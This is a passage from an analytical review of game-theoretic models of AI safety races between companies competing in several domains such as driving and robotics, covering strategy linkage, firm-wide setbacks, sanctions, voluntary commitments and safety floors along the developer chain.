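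The results were similar when players could also consider their own previous actions. Without linking, the main cooperative strategy is stable only if the benefit is at least twice the cost in every game. With linking, a different strategy is stable if the total benefit is at least twice the total cost. For example, if each game has a cost of 1 and the benefits are 4 and 1.5, the unlinked strategy is unstable in the second game, while the linked strategy is stable in both.

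However, linking slightly reduced cooperation in coordination games, where players can sustain cooperation without any threat. In all these simulations, the game never ends and later rounds count as much as earlier ones, which are the conditions under which retaliation is most likely to work.

### Linking on a network

In Donahue and colleagues' model, every player meets every other player in both games. Basak and Sengupta put the same two games on a two-layer network. Players can link their responses across the games only for neighbours they meet in both, and they respond to all other neighbours separately in each game.

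In the first setup, 100 players had the same neighbours in both layers. With four neighbours each, unlinked players cooperated 94.8% of the time in game 1 and 80.6% in game 2, so linking could add little. With more neighbours, unlinked players cooperated less in game 2, while linked players still cooperated at high rates in both games. Linking therefore seems more valuable when there are many competitors than when there are few.

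Basak and Sengupta then varied the overlap between the layers, giving each player 20 neighbours in each. As overlap rose from zero, overall cooperation fell and then recovered. Linking was harmful unless the overlap was above about 0.7, or 16 to 17 shared neighbours out of 20. At intermediate levels, players evolved strategies that were less likely to return cooperation from both shared and unshared neighbours.

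They also simulated the games on two real networks: marriage and business ties among Renaissance Florentine families, and lunch and work ties in a Danish computer science department. In each network, the two kinds of ties had an overlap of only about 0.3. If rivalries among companies overlap as little, linking may do more harm than good. This inference is tentative, because the range of overlaps where linking does harm comes from random networks in which everyone has 20 neighbours.

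The results also depend on how players copy strategies. In the overlap simulations, players updated their strategies in one layer at a time. In related simulations, this rule allowed an odd strategy to thrive. It cooperated when the other player had cooperated in both games or defected in both. A player who always defected could have exploited it, but such players rarely appeared because a newcomer had to start defecting in one game first and was punished in both. A company, however, could start cutting corners in all its domains at once.

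Linked strategies also spread the effects of mistakes from one game to another. When players misremembered what others had done in game 1 but not in game 2, cooperation in game 2 fell from 83% to 61% under linked strategies as the errors became more frequent, but stayed at about 85% under unlinked ones.

### Do people cooperate more when they can link games?

Experiments on firms that meet in several markets have given mixed results. Montez and colleagues list several that lend some support to the theory, one that found no effect and one that found less cooperation. Only the last used games that end at random, which gives all players the same expectations about the future. They used such games in their own test, in which 436 students in Lausanne each played two repeated games at once. Mutual cooperation paid 135 points in both games and mutual defection paid 60. Defecting against a cooperator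 paid 216 in the hard game but only 144 in the easy one. Some students played both games with the same partner, while others had a different partner in each.

From the third round on, each pair of games continued with a fixed probability, which serves as the discount factor. Given the payoffs, cooperation requires a probability of at least 0.11 in the easy game, 0.52 in the hard game, and 0.38 in both when players link them. At a probability of 0.5, playing both games with the same partner should therefore have made cooperation possible in the hard game.

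Having the same partner in both games, rather than a different one in each, made no clear difference to average cooperation in either game at any probability tested. But the students linked the games. At a probability of 0.5, when cooperative players faced a defection in just one game, 25% of those with a single partner responded by defecting in both, compared with 15% of those with two partners. Players with a single partner were also more likely to forgive the defection entirely (30% compared with 17%). Having a single partner made students more likely to cooperate in both games or defect in both, and less likely to cooperate in only one.

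A second experiment, with 128 new participants, let players see the result of the hard game before choosing in the easy one. Retaliation could then begin within the same round, and the theoretical threshold for cooperating in both games fell to 0.06. Players again linked the games, but overall cooperation still did not rise. *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), the published version, keeps this conclusion and describes such contact as a double-edged sword.

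The sessions lasted less than two hours, so they can't rule out the gains that Donahue and colleagues found after a long period of evolution. But companies in an AI race also have few chances to learn, so the experiment is the better guide to what they might do when they first try to restrain each other across domains.

### Could a long race restrain teams in a short one?

Retaliation within an early race comes too late to stop a rival from winning the prize. If the same two teams are also in a late race, the threat of retaliation there could deter misconduct in the early one, since the late race continues long after the early race ends. This is an inference, because none of the multichannel studies includes a race, and the published race models don't let teams respond in one domain to conduct in another.

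The payoffs of the standard race show roughly how large the threat would be. In an early race of 100 steps with a prize of 10,000 and a setback probability of 0.4, leaving out ordinary earnings, two safe teams can expect 5,000 each. A team that cuts corners against a safe rival can expect 60% of the prize, or 6,000, so cutting corners gains it 1,000.

Suppose the two teams also compete in a late race with the usual earnings, no exposure and a setback probability of 0.6. Each team earns 1 per round if both are safe, and an average of 0.8 if retaliation makes both unsafe. Retaliation therefore takes 0.2 per round from the cheater and would have to last 5,000 rounds to cancel the gain from cheating, even if teams valued distant profits as highly as immediate ones. If the early race takes two years, 5,000 rounds would take about a century.

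The threat becomes realistic if the late business is much larger. If all its earnings and costs were 100 times higher, the cheater would lose 20 per round, and 50 rounds, about a year, would be enough. A carmaker with large, steady sales has more to lose this way than a robotics start-up.

To deter cheating, retaliation must also leave the cheater worse off. In a late race without exposure and with a setback probability of 0.3, two unsafe teams average 1.4 each, compared with 1 each for two safe teams, so a rival that retaliated by cutting corners would leave the cheater better off.

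At a setback probability of 0.6, retaliation does hurt, but the late race is then a coordination game in which a team does best by matching its rival and UNSAFE is risk-dominant. When Basak and Sengupta simulated two coordination games, linking reduced cooperation from about 77% to 19% in the one where defection was risk-dominant. Their payoffs differ from those of the race, so this result suggests that linking could make the race less safe but doesn't establish that it would.

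Cutting corners is a strange way to enforce safety, because it exposes a second group of customers to danger. A company could instead lower its prices in the other domain or stop supplying its rival with chips or software. These responses hurt the rival without making any product less safe, though they may also be costly for the company.

Several practical conditions would also have to hold. The teams must be rivals in both domains, which Tesla and its main robotaxi competitors currently are not. They must be able to see each other's safety work, or at least its results. Someone must also be able to order retaliation across the whole company. Donahue and colleagues give independently managed subunits as an example of unlinked play, so a parent company that leaves each subsidiary to run its own race gives up the threat of retaliating in one domain for conduct in another.

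### The same threat can keep prices high

Economists developed this theory to explain collusion. If cheating in the first example means cutting prices instead of skipping tests, the arithmetic is the same. Linking the domains then keeps prices high in both, and customers lose the competition they would otherwise have had in domain 2. Thomas, writing at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, treats multimarket contact as a possible concern for regulators.

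Eizenberg and colleagues report that earlier studies, many of them of airlines, generally found higher prices where the same firms meet in more markets. These studies have difficulty proving cause and effect because firms choose which markets to enter. Still, real companies seem to have had more success with linkage than the students in Lausanne. The result was higher prices, which is poor evidence that companies would use linkage to make products safer.

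Firms can also collude by staying out of each other's markets, as Byford and Gans (2014) show in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, which extends Bernheim and Whinston's model. In AI, one company might stay out of robotics in return for a rival staying out of driving. Each race would have fewer competitors, which in the standard model makes safety easier to sustain. But customers would have less choice, and the remaining company could charge more and would have less reason to improve its product.

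Outsiders will find it hard to tell safety work from collusion, because both can slow a race. Two companies that delay a release may be finishing their tests or protecting sales of their existing products. A formal safety agreement can specify the tests without restricting prices, but an unspoken threat of retaliation has no such limits.

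## What do the models predict for two races run at once?

Running two races at once should make companies more careful if they would lose both prizes after a disaster in one, and less careful if shortcuts in one give them a lead in the other. No published model seems to couple AI races across domains as of early December 2026, so these predictions are new calculations based on the early-race payoffs of Han and colleagues. No simulation has tested them.

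### The nearest published models

Most recent work refines models of a single race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into discounting, the danger each firm creates for others, and the contest for the prize. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines how far firms push the technology before they stop. Han also models a race in one unnamed domain.

Two models connect firms through a supplier. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a producer of general-purpose AI invests first, and specialists then adapt the technology to their own domains. Poor safety work by the producer could therefore affect several domains, but the model has no prize for finishing first. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms competing in a single market pay for access to the same AI model, and both they and its provider invest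 in making it safer. The firms bear all the costs of accidents.

Economists have also studied how firms choose between lines of research. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) finds that competition puts too many resources into the areas with the highest returns. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) finds that firms race towards projects that are easy but less valuable. This work helps explain which races companies enter, but not how much care they take during a race.

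### One safety policy for both domains

Suppose two companies compete in both driving and robotics. The stake in each domain is v = B/W, the prize per round of safe development. As usual, UNSAFE work is 1.5 times as fast as SAFE work. The calculations leave out ordinary earnings and the cost of precautions, which matter little in an early race. In each domain, two SAFE companies each get half the stake. An UNSAFE company facing a SAFE one gets 1.5 times the stake, reduced by the risk of a setback, and the SAFE one gets nothing. Two UNSAFE companies each get 0.75 times the stake, reduced in the same way.

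If each company has a company-wide policy and a disaster destroys only the gains in its own domain, the two races behave like a single race. Its risk is the average of the two setback probabilities, weighted by the stakes, and the usual thresholds apply to that average. With a setback probability of 0.9 in driving and 0.5 in robotics, the results are:

| Stakes in driving and robotics | Average risk | Each of two safe companies | Unsafe company facing a safe one | Each of two unsafe companies | Imitation favours |
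|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.70 | 100 | 90 | 45 | UNSAFE |
| 150 and 50 | 0.80 | 100 | 60 | 30 | SAFE |

If the two races were run separately, driving would become safe, because 0.9 is above the imitation threshold of 0.78, and robotics would become unsafe. If each company sets one policy for both races and the stakes are equal, driving becomes unsafe too. If driving has three times the stake of robotics, a company-wide policy makes robotics safe as well. Both races switch from unsafe to safe when driving accounts for about 69% of the total stake, or 2.3 times the robotics stake.

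When the stakes are equal, an industry that starts out safe could still remain so, because a company that switches to UNSAFE while its rival stays SAFE gets 90 instead of 100.

Companies can only act on the stakes they expect. If driving is worth three times as much as robotics but managers believe forecasts that the two are worth the same, the average risk they respond to falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Overestimating the value of robotics could therefore make cars less safe.

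An early race can also determine the safety policy of a company's steady business. Suppose the driving business is a late race, such as software that assists a human driver, with a setback probability of 0.9 and no exposure. Robotics is still an early race with a stake of 100 and a risk of 0.5. Imitation then favours a company-wide policy of SAFE only if the driving market is at least about 54 times its standard size, with total earnings of roughly 216 per round.

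### When one disaster costs a company everything

If setbacks are firm-wide, a company that cuts corners in both domains keeps its gains only if it avoids setbacks in both. If each domain has a setback probability of 0.6 and the setbacks are independent, it keeps them with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The combined risk of 0.84 is above the 0.78 threshold, so imitation favours SAFE. If each setback affected only its own domain, the average risk would be 0.6 and UNSAFE would spread.

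The stakes no longer matter, because any disaster destroys everything. If both domains are equally risky, imitation favours SAFE once the risk in each exceeds 0.53, and companies collectively prefer SAFE above 0.18. The dilemma zone therefore moves to lower risks and narrows somewhat.

This result depends on the disasters being largely independent, which they may not be if both products use the same software. If they always happen together, the combined risk is only 0.6 and UNSAFE spreads again. A much weaker correlation is enough to reverse the result, since independent disasters would both happen 36% of the time and imitation stops favouring SAFE once both happen more than 42% of the time. Shared software weakens the deterrent because a company already risking disaster in one domain adds little risk by cutting corners in the other.

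A disaster may also destroy only part of a company's gains elsewhere. With two independent risks of 0.6, a disaster in one domain would have to destroy about 74% of the gains in the other before imitation favoured SAFE. Waymo's freeway ban had little visible effect on the rest of Alphabet, so a loss that large seems more plausible for a company that depends on one main business.

### A separate policy in each domain

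Two races may not run independently, even if companies can be careful in one domain and careless in the other and a setback in one domain doesn't carry over to the other. *A Geometric Embedding Approach to Multiple Games and Multiple Populations* (2024) describes Hashimoto's result that when a population plays two games, the dynamics don't generally split into one process per game unless the strategies in the two games start out statistically independent.

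For example, suppose the risk is 0.9 in driving and 0.5 in robotics, the stakes are 100 in each, and half the companies are careful in each domain. Careful companies average 25 in both domains, while careless ones average 11.25 in driving and 56.25 in robotics. If companies' conduct in the two domains is unrelated, driving moves towards SAFE and robotics towards UNSAFE. But if the same half of companies is careful in both, they average 50 in total and the others average 67.5. Rivals that copy a company's whole set of practices then copy carelessness in driving too, even though careless companies average less there.

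This would change if a company tried being careful in driving and careless in robotics, because it would earn 81.25 and others would copy it. Such mixtures can be slow to appear, and chance can favour particular combinations. *Multigame Effect in Finite Populations Induces Strategy Linkage Between Two Games* (2013) finds that the strategies in two games can become linked in a finite population even when the payoffs are simply added. *Emergent route towards cooperation in interacting games* (2021), which studies two games on a lattice, likewise argues that one-game models are reasonable only if the games evolve independently.

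A firm-wide setback connects the domains more directly. Suppose the stakes are equal and the rival is SAFE in both. A company that is also SAFE in both gets half of each prize, or v in total. If it cuts corners only in driving and setbacks are separate, it gets 1.5v(1 − p_r) from driving and still gets 0.5v from robotics. The total exceeds v if the risk, p_r, is below 0.67. With a firm-wide setback, the company could lose its share of the robotics prize too, so its total is (1 − p_r)(1.5v + 0.5v). This exceeds v only if the risk is below 0.50.

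Firm-wide setbacks restrain a company more when it has more to lose in the other domain. If the robotics stake is r times the driving stake, cutting corners in driving is worthwhile only when the risk is below 2/(3 + r). This limit is 0.33 when the robotics stake is three times the driving stake and 0.60 when it is a third. Setbacks also restrain leaders more than laggards. A company certain to win the robotics race has a limit of 0.40 when the stakes are equal, while one certain to lose has nothing at stake there, so its limit remains 0.67.

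Running two races at once can also lead a company to cut corners in one domain and stay safe in the other. If both domains carry a risk of 0.4, a company facing a safe rival gets v by staying safe in both, 1.2v by cutting corners in one, and 1.08v by cutting corners in both. A company that has cut corners in one domain has a larger prize to protect there, which makes cutting corners in the second less attractive. It does so in both only when the risk is below 0.33.

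Once rivals respond, the outcome depends on which strategy spreads. With firm-wide setbacks and equal risks, being SAFE in both domains is risk-dominant over cutting corners in one when the risk exceeds 0.54. The threshold for a company-wide policy is almost the same, at 0.53, so what a disaster destroys matters more here than whether the company sets one policy or two.

This deterrent does not prevent brief shortcuts, just as in a single race. Over 100 steps, a company that plays UNSAFE in driving for two rounds beats an always-safe rival to that prize. Even if the setback probability is 0.9 and a setback affects the whole firm, the company can expect about 1.48v instead of v.

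### When shortcuts in one domain speed up the other

Now suppose that technology carries over from driving to robotics. A company that plays UNSAFE in driving then moves at speed 1.1 in robotics, relative to its safe rival's speed of 1, even though it follows every precaution in robotics. This would happen if each step in driving also counted as a quarter of a step in robotics for both companies, because the UNSAFE company would then make 1.375 steps in robotics for every 1.25 its rival makes.

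The small lead wins the whole robotics prize, worth 1.1v per round. With separate setbacks, this alone exceeds the v that the company would get by being SAFE in both domains, so cutting corners in driving gives a higher payoff even if a driving disaster is certain. With firm-wide setbacks, the company gets (1 − p_r)(1.5v + 1.1v), so cutting corners gives a higher payoff only if the risk is below 0.615.

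If the rival does the same, the advantage disappears, because both companies then move at speed 1.1 in robotics and share that prize. With separate setbacks, they would do better if both were careful whenever the driving risk exceeds 0.40, but imitation favours cutting corners at every risk, so the dilemma zone covers all risks above 0.40. With firm-wide setbacks, imitation favours SAFE again once the risk exceeds 0.74.

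A robotics specialist that stays SAFE always loses to a company with speed 1.1, so it has no prize to protect. It can win at speed 1.5 by cutting corners, which is worthwhile at any risk below 1. Unsafe development in the driving race can therefore lead to unsafe development at a firm that works only on robotics.

These results depend on the winner taking nearly the whole prize. A 10% speed advantage is worth so much only because it raises a racer's share of the robotics prize from half to all. If the winner gets a share w and the loser gets the rest, the robotics prize yields 1.1wv, which exceeds v only when w is above 0.91. At w = 0.75, cutting corners is no longer worthwhile once the driving risk reaches 0.84.

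The companies could also divide a stream of income in each domain in proportion to their speeds, as they divide ordinary earnings in the standard race. A speed of 1.1 would raise the company's share of robotics from 50% to 52.4%. Cutting corners in driving is then profitable when the risk is below 0.21, compared with 0.17 if no technology carried over. *Racing to Ruin* uses a related contest in its leading example, where firms share a prize instead of one firm taking all of it. Suppose each company's share is proportional to its speed raised to the tenth power, so that a small lead in speed brings a much larger share. Cutting corners still stops being profitable at a risk of 0.72.

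### When two races share one workforce

A shared budget can lead companies to leave one of the races. Suppose speed is proportional to the number of engineers, and a company that splits them evenly moves at speed 1 in both domains. If it moves a tenth of its robotics engineers to driving, it reaches 1.1 in driving and falls to 0.9 in robotics. Against an evenly split rival, it wins the driving prize and loses the robotics prize, for a total of 1.1v instead of v. Its rival could then concentrate on robotics. If one company puts all its engineers into driving and the other puts all of its engineers into robotics, each moves at speed 2 and gets 2v without cutting corners.

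When the prizes are unequal, both companies may enter the same race. If the driving prize is more than twice the robotics prize, half the driving prize is worth more than the whole robotics prize, so both companies put everyone into driving. This matches Hopenhayn and Squintani's conclusion about high-return research, and it brings back the safety dilemma of a single race.

Adding staff to one domain doesn't necessarily make work there safer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. Whether the added resources raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once it arrives depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though success has a negative expected value for them.

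### What a multiplex network could add

So far, both companies have competed in both domains. A network can also include specialists. The smallest useful example has three firms: a driving specialist, a robotics specialist, and a company that races the first in driving and the second in robotics. Tesla is currently in a position similar to the third firm's.

In this example, the risk is 0.9 in driving and 0.5 in robotics, the stakes are 100 in each, and setbacks are separate. The company in the middle has a company-wide policy, and each firm copies a rival with higher total earnings.

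| Stage | Driving specialist | Two-domain company | Robotics specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are SAFE | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| The robotics specialist tries UNSAFE | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| The two-domain company copies it | 0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| The driving specialist copies the company | 7.5 | 45 | 37.5 |

All three end up with less than they had at the start, and driving becomes unsafe even though its risk of 0.9 should favour SAFE. Each firm that copies gains at first, so firms that calculate their payoffs could follow the same path. If the two-domain company set a separate policy for each domain, it would copy the specialist only in robotics, and driving would stay safe.

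If a setback hits the whole firm, a company that calculates its expected payoff would not switch to UNSAFE in both domains. After switching, it would survive with a probability of only 0.05, and its expected payoff would fall from 50 to 11.25. A company that copies higher earners would still switch, because it sees a robotics specialist earning 75. The specialist has no car business to lose, so its success is a poor guide for a company that has one.

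Models with larger networks could show how often such chains occur and what stops them. They could vary how many firms compete in both domains and whether the same firms are hubs in both, two features that strongly affect cooperation in other multiplex games. Models could also represent the divisions inside a company. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues suggest hierarchical models of AI agents, in which individuals interact with each other and so do organisations. In a hierarchical race model, a robotics division could copy outside robot makers while its headquarters decides how much freedom it has.

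### Which predictions are robust?

The following table gives the calculated risk thresholds under four ways of rewarding speed. In the second column of results, companies count total prizes, so finishing early has no value beyond winning. In the last column, companies split each stake in proportion to their speed. The last four rows assume equal stakes and a rival that is SAFE in both domains.

| | Winner takes all | Winner takes all, total prizes | Winner gets 75% | Shares follow speed |
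|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company-wide policy: imitation favours SAFE above** | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| **Cutting corners in one domain pays below: separate setbacks** | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| **The same, with firm-wide setbacks** | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| **The same, with shared technology and separate setbacks** | Any risk | Any risk | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| **The same, with shared technology and firm-wide setbacks** | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

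Under every rule, firm-wide setbacks narrow the range of risks over which cutting corners is worthwhile, and shared technology widens it. The direction of these effects seems more reliable than any particular threshold. The equal-stakes example with an average risk of 0.70 is fragile because it leads to UNSAFE only in the first column and to SAFE in the other three.

Whether SAFE spreads also depends on how much faster UNSAFE work is. With a company-wide policy and stakes of three to one, SAFE spreads only if UNSAFE work is less than 1.67 times as fast as SAFE work. In the example with two risks of 0.6 and a firm-wide setback, the limit is about 2.1 times. The real speed advantage is unknown, so neither example can be used to forecast what an actual company will do.

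Adding rivals can also undo the benefit of firm-wide setbacks. When three companies compete in both races, imitation favours SAFE only above a risk of 0.88, so the combined risk of 0.84 is no longer enough.

People may not respond to the change in risk. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, raising the risk from 60% to 90% made no clear difference, so a firm-wide setback that raises it from 60% to 84% might change little, at least until a company has seen a disaster elsewhere.

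### How to test them

A simulation could start with 100 companies that all race one another in both domains. With no ties between the races and a separate copying process for each, it should reproduce the published thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78. Adding one tie at a time would then test each tie's predicted effect. With a company-wide policy and risks of 0.9 and 0.5, conduct should change when driving reaches 69% of the total stake. With two independent risks of 0.6, conduct should change when a disaster destroys about 74% of the gains in the other domain.

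The next step would be to put the firms on two layers and vary the number of specialists. Each setting should run once with firms comparing total earnings and once with firms comparing results within a domain. Some runs should include only a dozen firms, since few AI markets have hundreds. A second domain increases the payoff differences between firms, which strengthens the effect of success on copying, so a fair comparison with a single race would need to check several values of the intensity of selection β.

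The simulated companies also need strategies beyond always-safe and always-unsafe, including ones that respond to a rival and ones that cut corners for only a few rounds. The races should end at different times, because a company that has already collected the driving prize may no longer lose it in a robotics disaster. Han's version of the race would make this easy, because after each round another is needed with a fixed probability. A probability of 0.99 gives an average length of 100 rounds.

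An experiment could test how firm-wide setbacks affect people's choices. Participants could run two races at once against computer rivals that always play SAFE, with payoffs taken from Fernández Domingos and Han. They would choose one action for each race at the start and keep it throughout, which rules out brief shortcuts. If races last nine rounds on average, cutting corners in one race raises expected earnings when the maximum risk is below about 51% with separate setbacks, or about 35% with a firm-wide one. At a maximum risk of 45%, participants who maximise their expected earnings should cut corners in at least one race under separate setbacks and in neither under firm-wide ones.

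Language models could play the same game cheaply, but they would have to keep track of two races, and some already struggle with one. Pham and colleagues check that a model can recall the rules, reconstruct the state of the race and calculate payoffs before interpreting its choices. They also count each race, rather than each decision, as one independent observation, because an early choice affects every later round. In a coupled game, each pair of races would have to count as one observation.

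## What do safety rules and agreements do when a firm works in several domains?

A safety rule that helps in one domain can do harm in another, because developers in race models do better with UNSAFE work when the risk of disaster is low. Separate rules therefore work best for a firm with one risky and one low-risk domain, unless the domains share technology or the firm applies one policy everywhere. Published models support only parts of this answer. They cover sanctions, rewards and agreements in a single race, and safety requirements in a chain of developers, but none includes a rule for a firm that runs several races. The multi-domain figures below are therefore new calculations.

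### Sanctions and rewards that change a rival's speed

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added two strategies to the standard early race. A sanctioning team always plays SAFE. If its rival plays UNSAFE, it then gives up some speed to slow the rival down. It might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share technology. A rewarding team also always plays SAFE, but it gives up some speed to help a safe rival move faster, for instance by lending staff.

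Suppose a sanction costs both teams the same speed, a. The slowed unsafe team then needs r = (W − a)/(s − a) rounds to finish, and the payoffs make the sanctioning team risk-dominant over an always-unsafe one when

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a race of 100 steps, this gives:

| Speed each team loses | Sanctioning team's speed | Unsafe team's speed | Sanctioning team is risk-dominant above |
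|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 or more | Stopped | Stopped | 0.33 |

In the first three rows, the unsafe team still wins. The sanction works only by delaying the win, which lowers the unsafe team's average payoff per round. If teams count total prizes instead, the delay does not reduce the unsafe team's payoff, and the threshold stays at 0.67 unless the sanction stops that team completely or lets its rival overtake it.

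A more efficient sanction lets the sanctioning team overtake the unsafe one. If the sanction slows the sanctioning team by 0.3 and the unsafe team by 1, their speeds fall to 0.7 and 0.5, and the sanctioning team wins the whole prize. It averages 71.5 per round, compared with 1.7 for the unsafe team.

Sanctions help in the dilemma zone but cause over-regulation in the innovation zone. At a setback probability of 0.1, two unsafe teams earn an average of 69.3 each, while two safe teams earn 51 each. A single sanctioning team among unsafe ones earns 71.5, so others copy it, and the population moves towards an outcome where everyone earns about a quarter less than if all had stayed unsafe. In the simulations, efficient sanctions made UNSAFE less common at low risk, even though teams would have done better by keeping it.

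Sanctions also don't keep unsafe teams out permanently. When every team is safe, there is nobody to punish, so always-safe teams do as well as sanctioning ones and can spread by chance. Unsafe teams can then exploit them until sanctioning teams return.

Rewards have a different weakness, because a rewarding team that meets an always-safe one speeds up its rival, gets no help back and loses the race. So rewarding teams remain rare, but they can still push out unsafe teams before being replaced by always-safe ones. If g is the speed a team gains from help minus the speed it gives up, the rewarding strategy is risk-dominant over always-unsafe when p_r > 1 − (1 + g)/(3s).

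In the dilemma zone, sanctions usually reduced UNSAFE at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better when teams gave up a lot of speed to help their rivals gain much more, such as slowing down by 1.5 steps per round to speed a rival up by 3. Two teams that reward each other this way each advance 2.5 steps per round, compared with 1.5 for unsafe work. The result therefore assumes that careful teams save more time by helping each other than they would by skipping precautions, which is optimistic for competing companies.

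Rewards had the advantage of not suppressing UNSAFE in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and strong sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. If a firm works in several domains, the right instrument may differ between its products.

### Voluntary commitments

A regulator often learns how risky a technology is only after many people use it, when changing course is hard. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a scheme that works when the risk is still unknown.

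Before the race, each team decides whether to commit to playing SAFE in every round. Neither team has a special role as proposer, and the agreement holds only if both commit. Committing carries a small cost. A team that refuses can cut corners without punishment, but a team that commits and then plays UNSAFE loses speed. Either its partner or an outside institution imposes this sanction. The version with sanctions by partners has five strategies:

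| Strategy | Commits? | Conduct under an agreement | Conduct without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctioning committer** | Yes | SAFE, and slows a rival that cheats | UNSAFE |
| **Lenient committer** | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| **Cheat** | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| **Independent safe team** | No | None possible | SAFE |
| **Open risk-taker** | No | None possible | UNSAFE |

With a speed advantage of 1.5, teams that openly took risks dominated in the innovation zone, while teams that made commitments and imposed sanctions dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher risks, independent safe teams dominated. Most teams in each zone therefore did what was collectively preferred.

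Committers do well against open risk-takers because they respond to a refusal with UNSAFE. Let X be what each of two unsafe teams earns after allowing for setbacks. When a committer meets an open risk-taker, both earn X, so the risk-taker gains no advantage. Two committers earn 51 each, ignoring the small payoff they give up to commit. The committer is therefore risk-dominant when 51 + X > X + X, which simplifies to 51 > X. SAFE is collectively preferred under the same condition, so the dilemma between these two strategies disappears.

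Cheats are harder to deal with. If punishing a cheat slows the committer as much as it slows the cheat, some cheats survive. Cheats do much worse when the punishment slows them a lot and the committer only a little.

Commitments work better than punishing every unsafe team at low risk, where they avoid the over-regulation that efficient sanctions cause, and in the lower dilemma zone, where they reduce UNSAFE behaviour even when sanctions are inefficient. At setback probabilities of 0.75 and 0.9, SAFE dominated under both schemes, so the choice between them mattered little. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing, and they held under weaker and stronger selection. Safety outcomes were also similar in a version of the model where committers played SAFE even without an agreement.

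These findings fit earlier work on cooperation. Han reports that asking for a commitment first, and demanding compensation from those who break it, produced more cooperation than punishment without an agreement. This holds only when the cost of arranging the agreement is low enough compared with the benefit of cooperation.

The scheme serves developers better than the public because it leaves a domain unsafe whenever developers earn more that way, even if a disaster would injure people outside the agreement. A regulator could let companies opt out of extra precautions for a fenced-off warehouse robot, but this would be hard to defend for a car on a public road.

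The model also assumes that someone notices each violation and can slow the violator in the next round. Even if a written agreement lists the required tests, someone still has to check whether each company ran them.

### When a rule reaches only part of the chain

Proposed laws usually distinguish companies that develop general-purpose AI from those that adapt it to particular uses. Some, including the EU AI Act, do so partly by how much computation a model required.

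*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, examines which AI developers a safety rule should cover. It uses a sequential game rather than an evolutionary one, so the players look ahead and choose their best option instead of copying each other.

A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, called a safety floor, for the generalist, the specialist or both. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist then invests in the technology, and the specialist decides whether to develop it further or abandon it. If either withdraws, both get nothing.

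In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and revenue equals the final level of safety. Raising safety by some amount costs a company the square of that amount. Suppose the companies share revenue equally.

Without a rule, the specialist gets half of each extra unit of revenue, so it adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. The generalist knows this and also contributes 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 in costs, and keeps about 0.188.

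Now suppose a regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49. The generalist can then skip safety work. The specialist would prefer to stop at 0.25, but it must reach 0.49 or leave the market. Reaching 0.49 costs it 0.2401 and earns it 0.245, so it stays for a tiny profit. The generalist earns 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than it made before, but final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

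The fall is larger with a weaker floor. With equal revenue shares, the generalist prefers to do nothing once the floor exceeds 0.375, because half of 0.375 equals its original profit. A floor of 0.38 therefore cuts final safety by almost a quarter. The payoffs give these outcomes:

| Safety floor | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
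| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the specialist backfires. The proof covers the version with safety alone and costs that rise with the square of the work. In their example with the 0.49 floor, the companies choose the division that maximises their combined profit. The generalist takes 87.75% of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and final safety is again 0.49.

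Safety floors on both companies can leave both better off than no rule, as in the last row. Each company's safety work raises the other's revenue, but neither counts that benefit when deciding how much to do. Both would gain from a promise to do more, but once the generalist has invested, the specialist would profit by breaking its promise. The regulation makes the promise binding. A strong floor on the specialist alone can reach the same level of safety, but the generalist then keeps all the profit.

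In a second version, customers also pay for performance. In one example, one generalist supplies specialists in three domains. A safety floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three domains and in total. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the generalist avoided this and raised safety without reducing performance.

This mechanism requires separate companies. If one firm did both jobs with the costs in the table, it would count the full revenue from each improvement and choose a safety level of 1 without any rule. A company like XPENG, which uses its own AI model in its cars and robots, therefore has less reason to leave safety work to a later stage than a generalist that sells its model to others. The theoretical model leaves out competition, however, so the integrated firm might still neglect safety to beat a rival.

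Making companies liable for accidents can run into a similar problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the standard argument from the economics of accident law that, when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes a case in which moving liability to the company that supplies the model leaves investment in safety unchanged, because the supplier passes the cost to its customers through higher fees. The supplier would find it harder to pass on a required level of testing.

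### Who makes the regulator enforce the rules?

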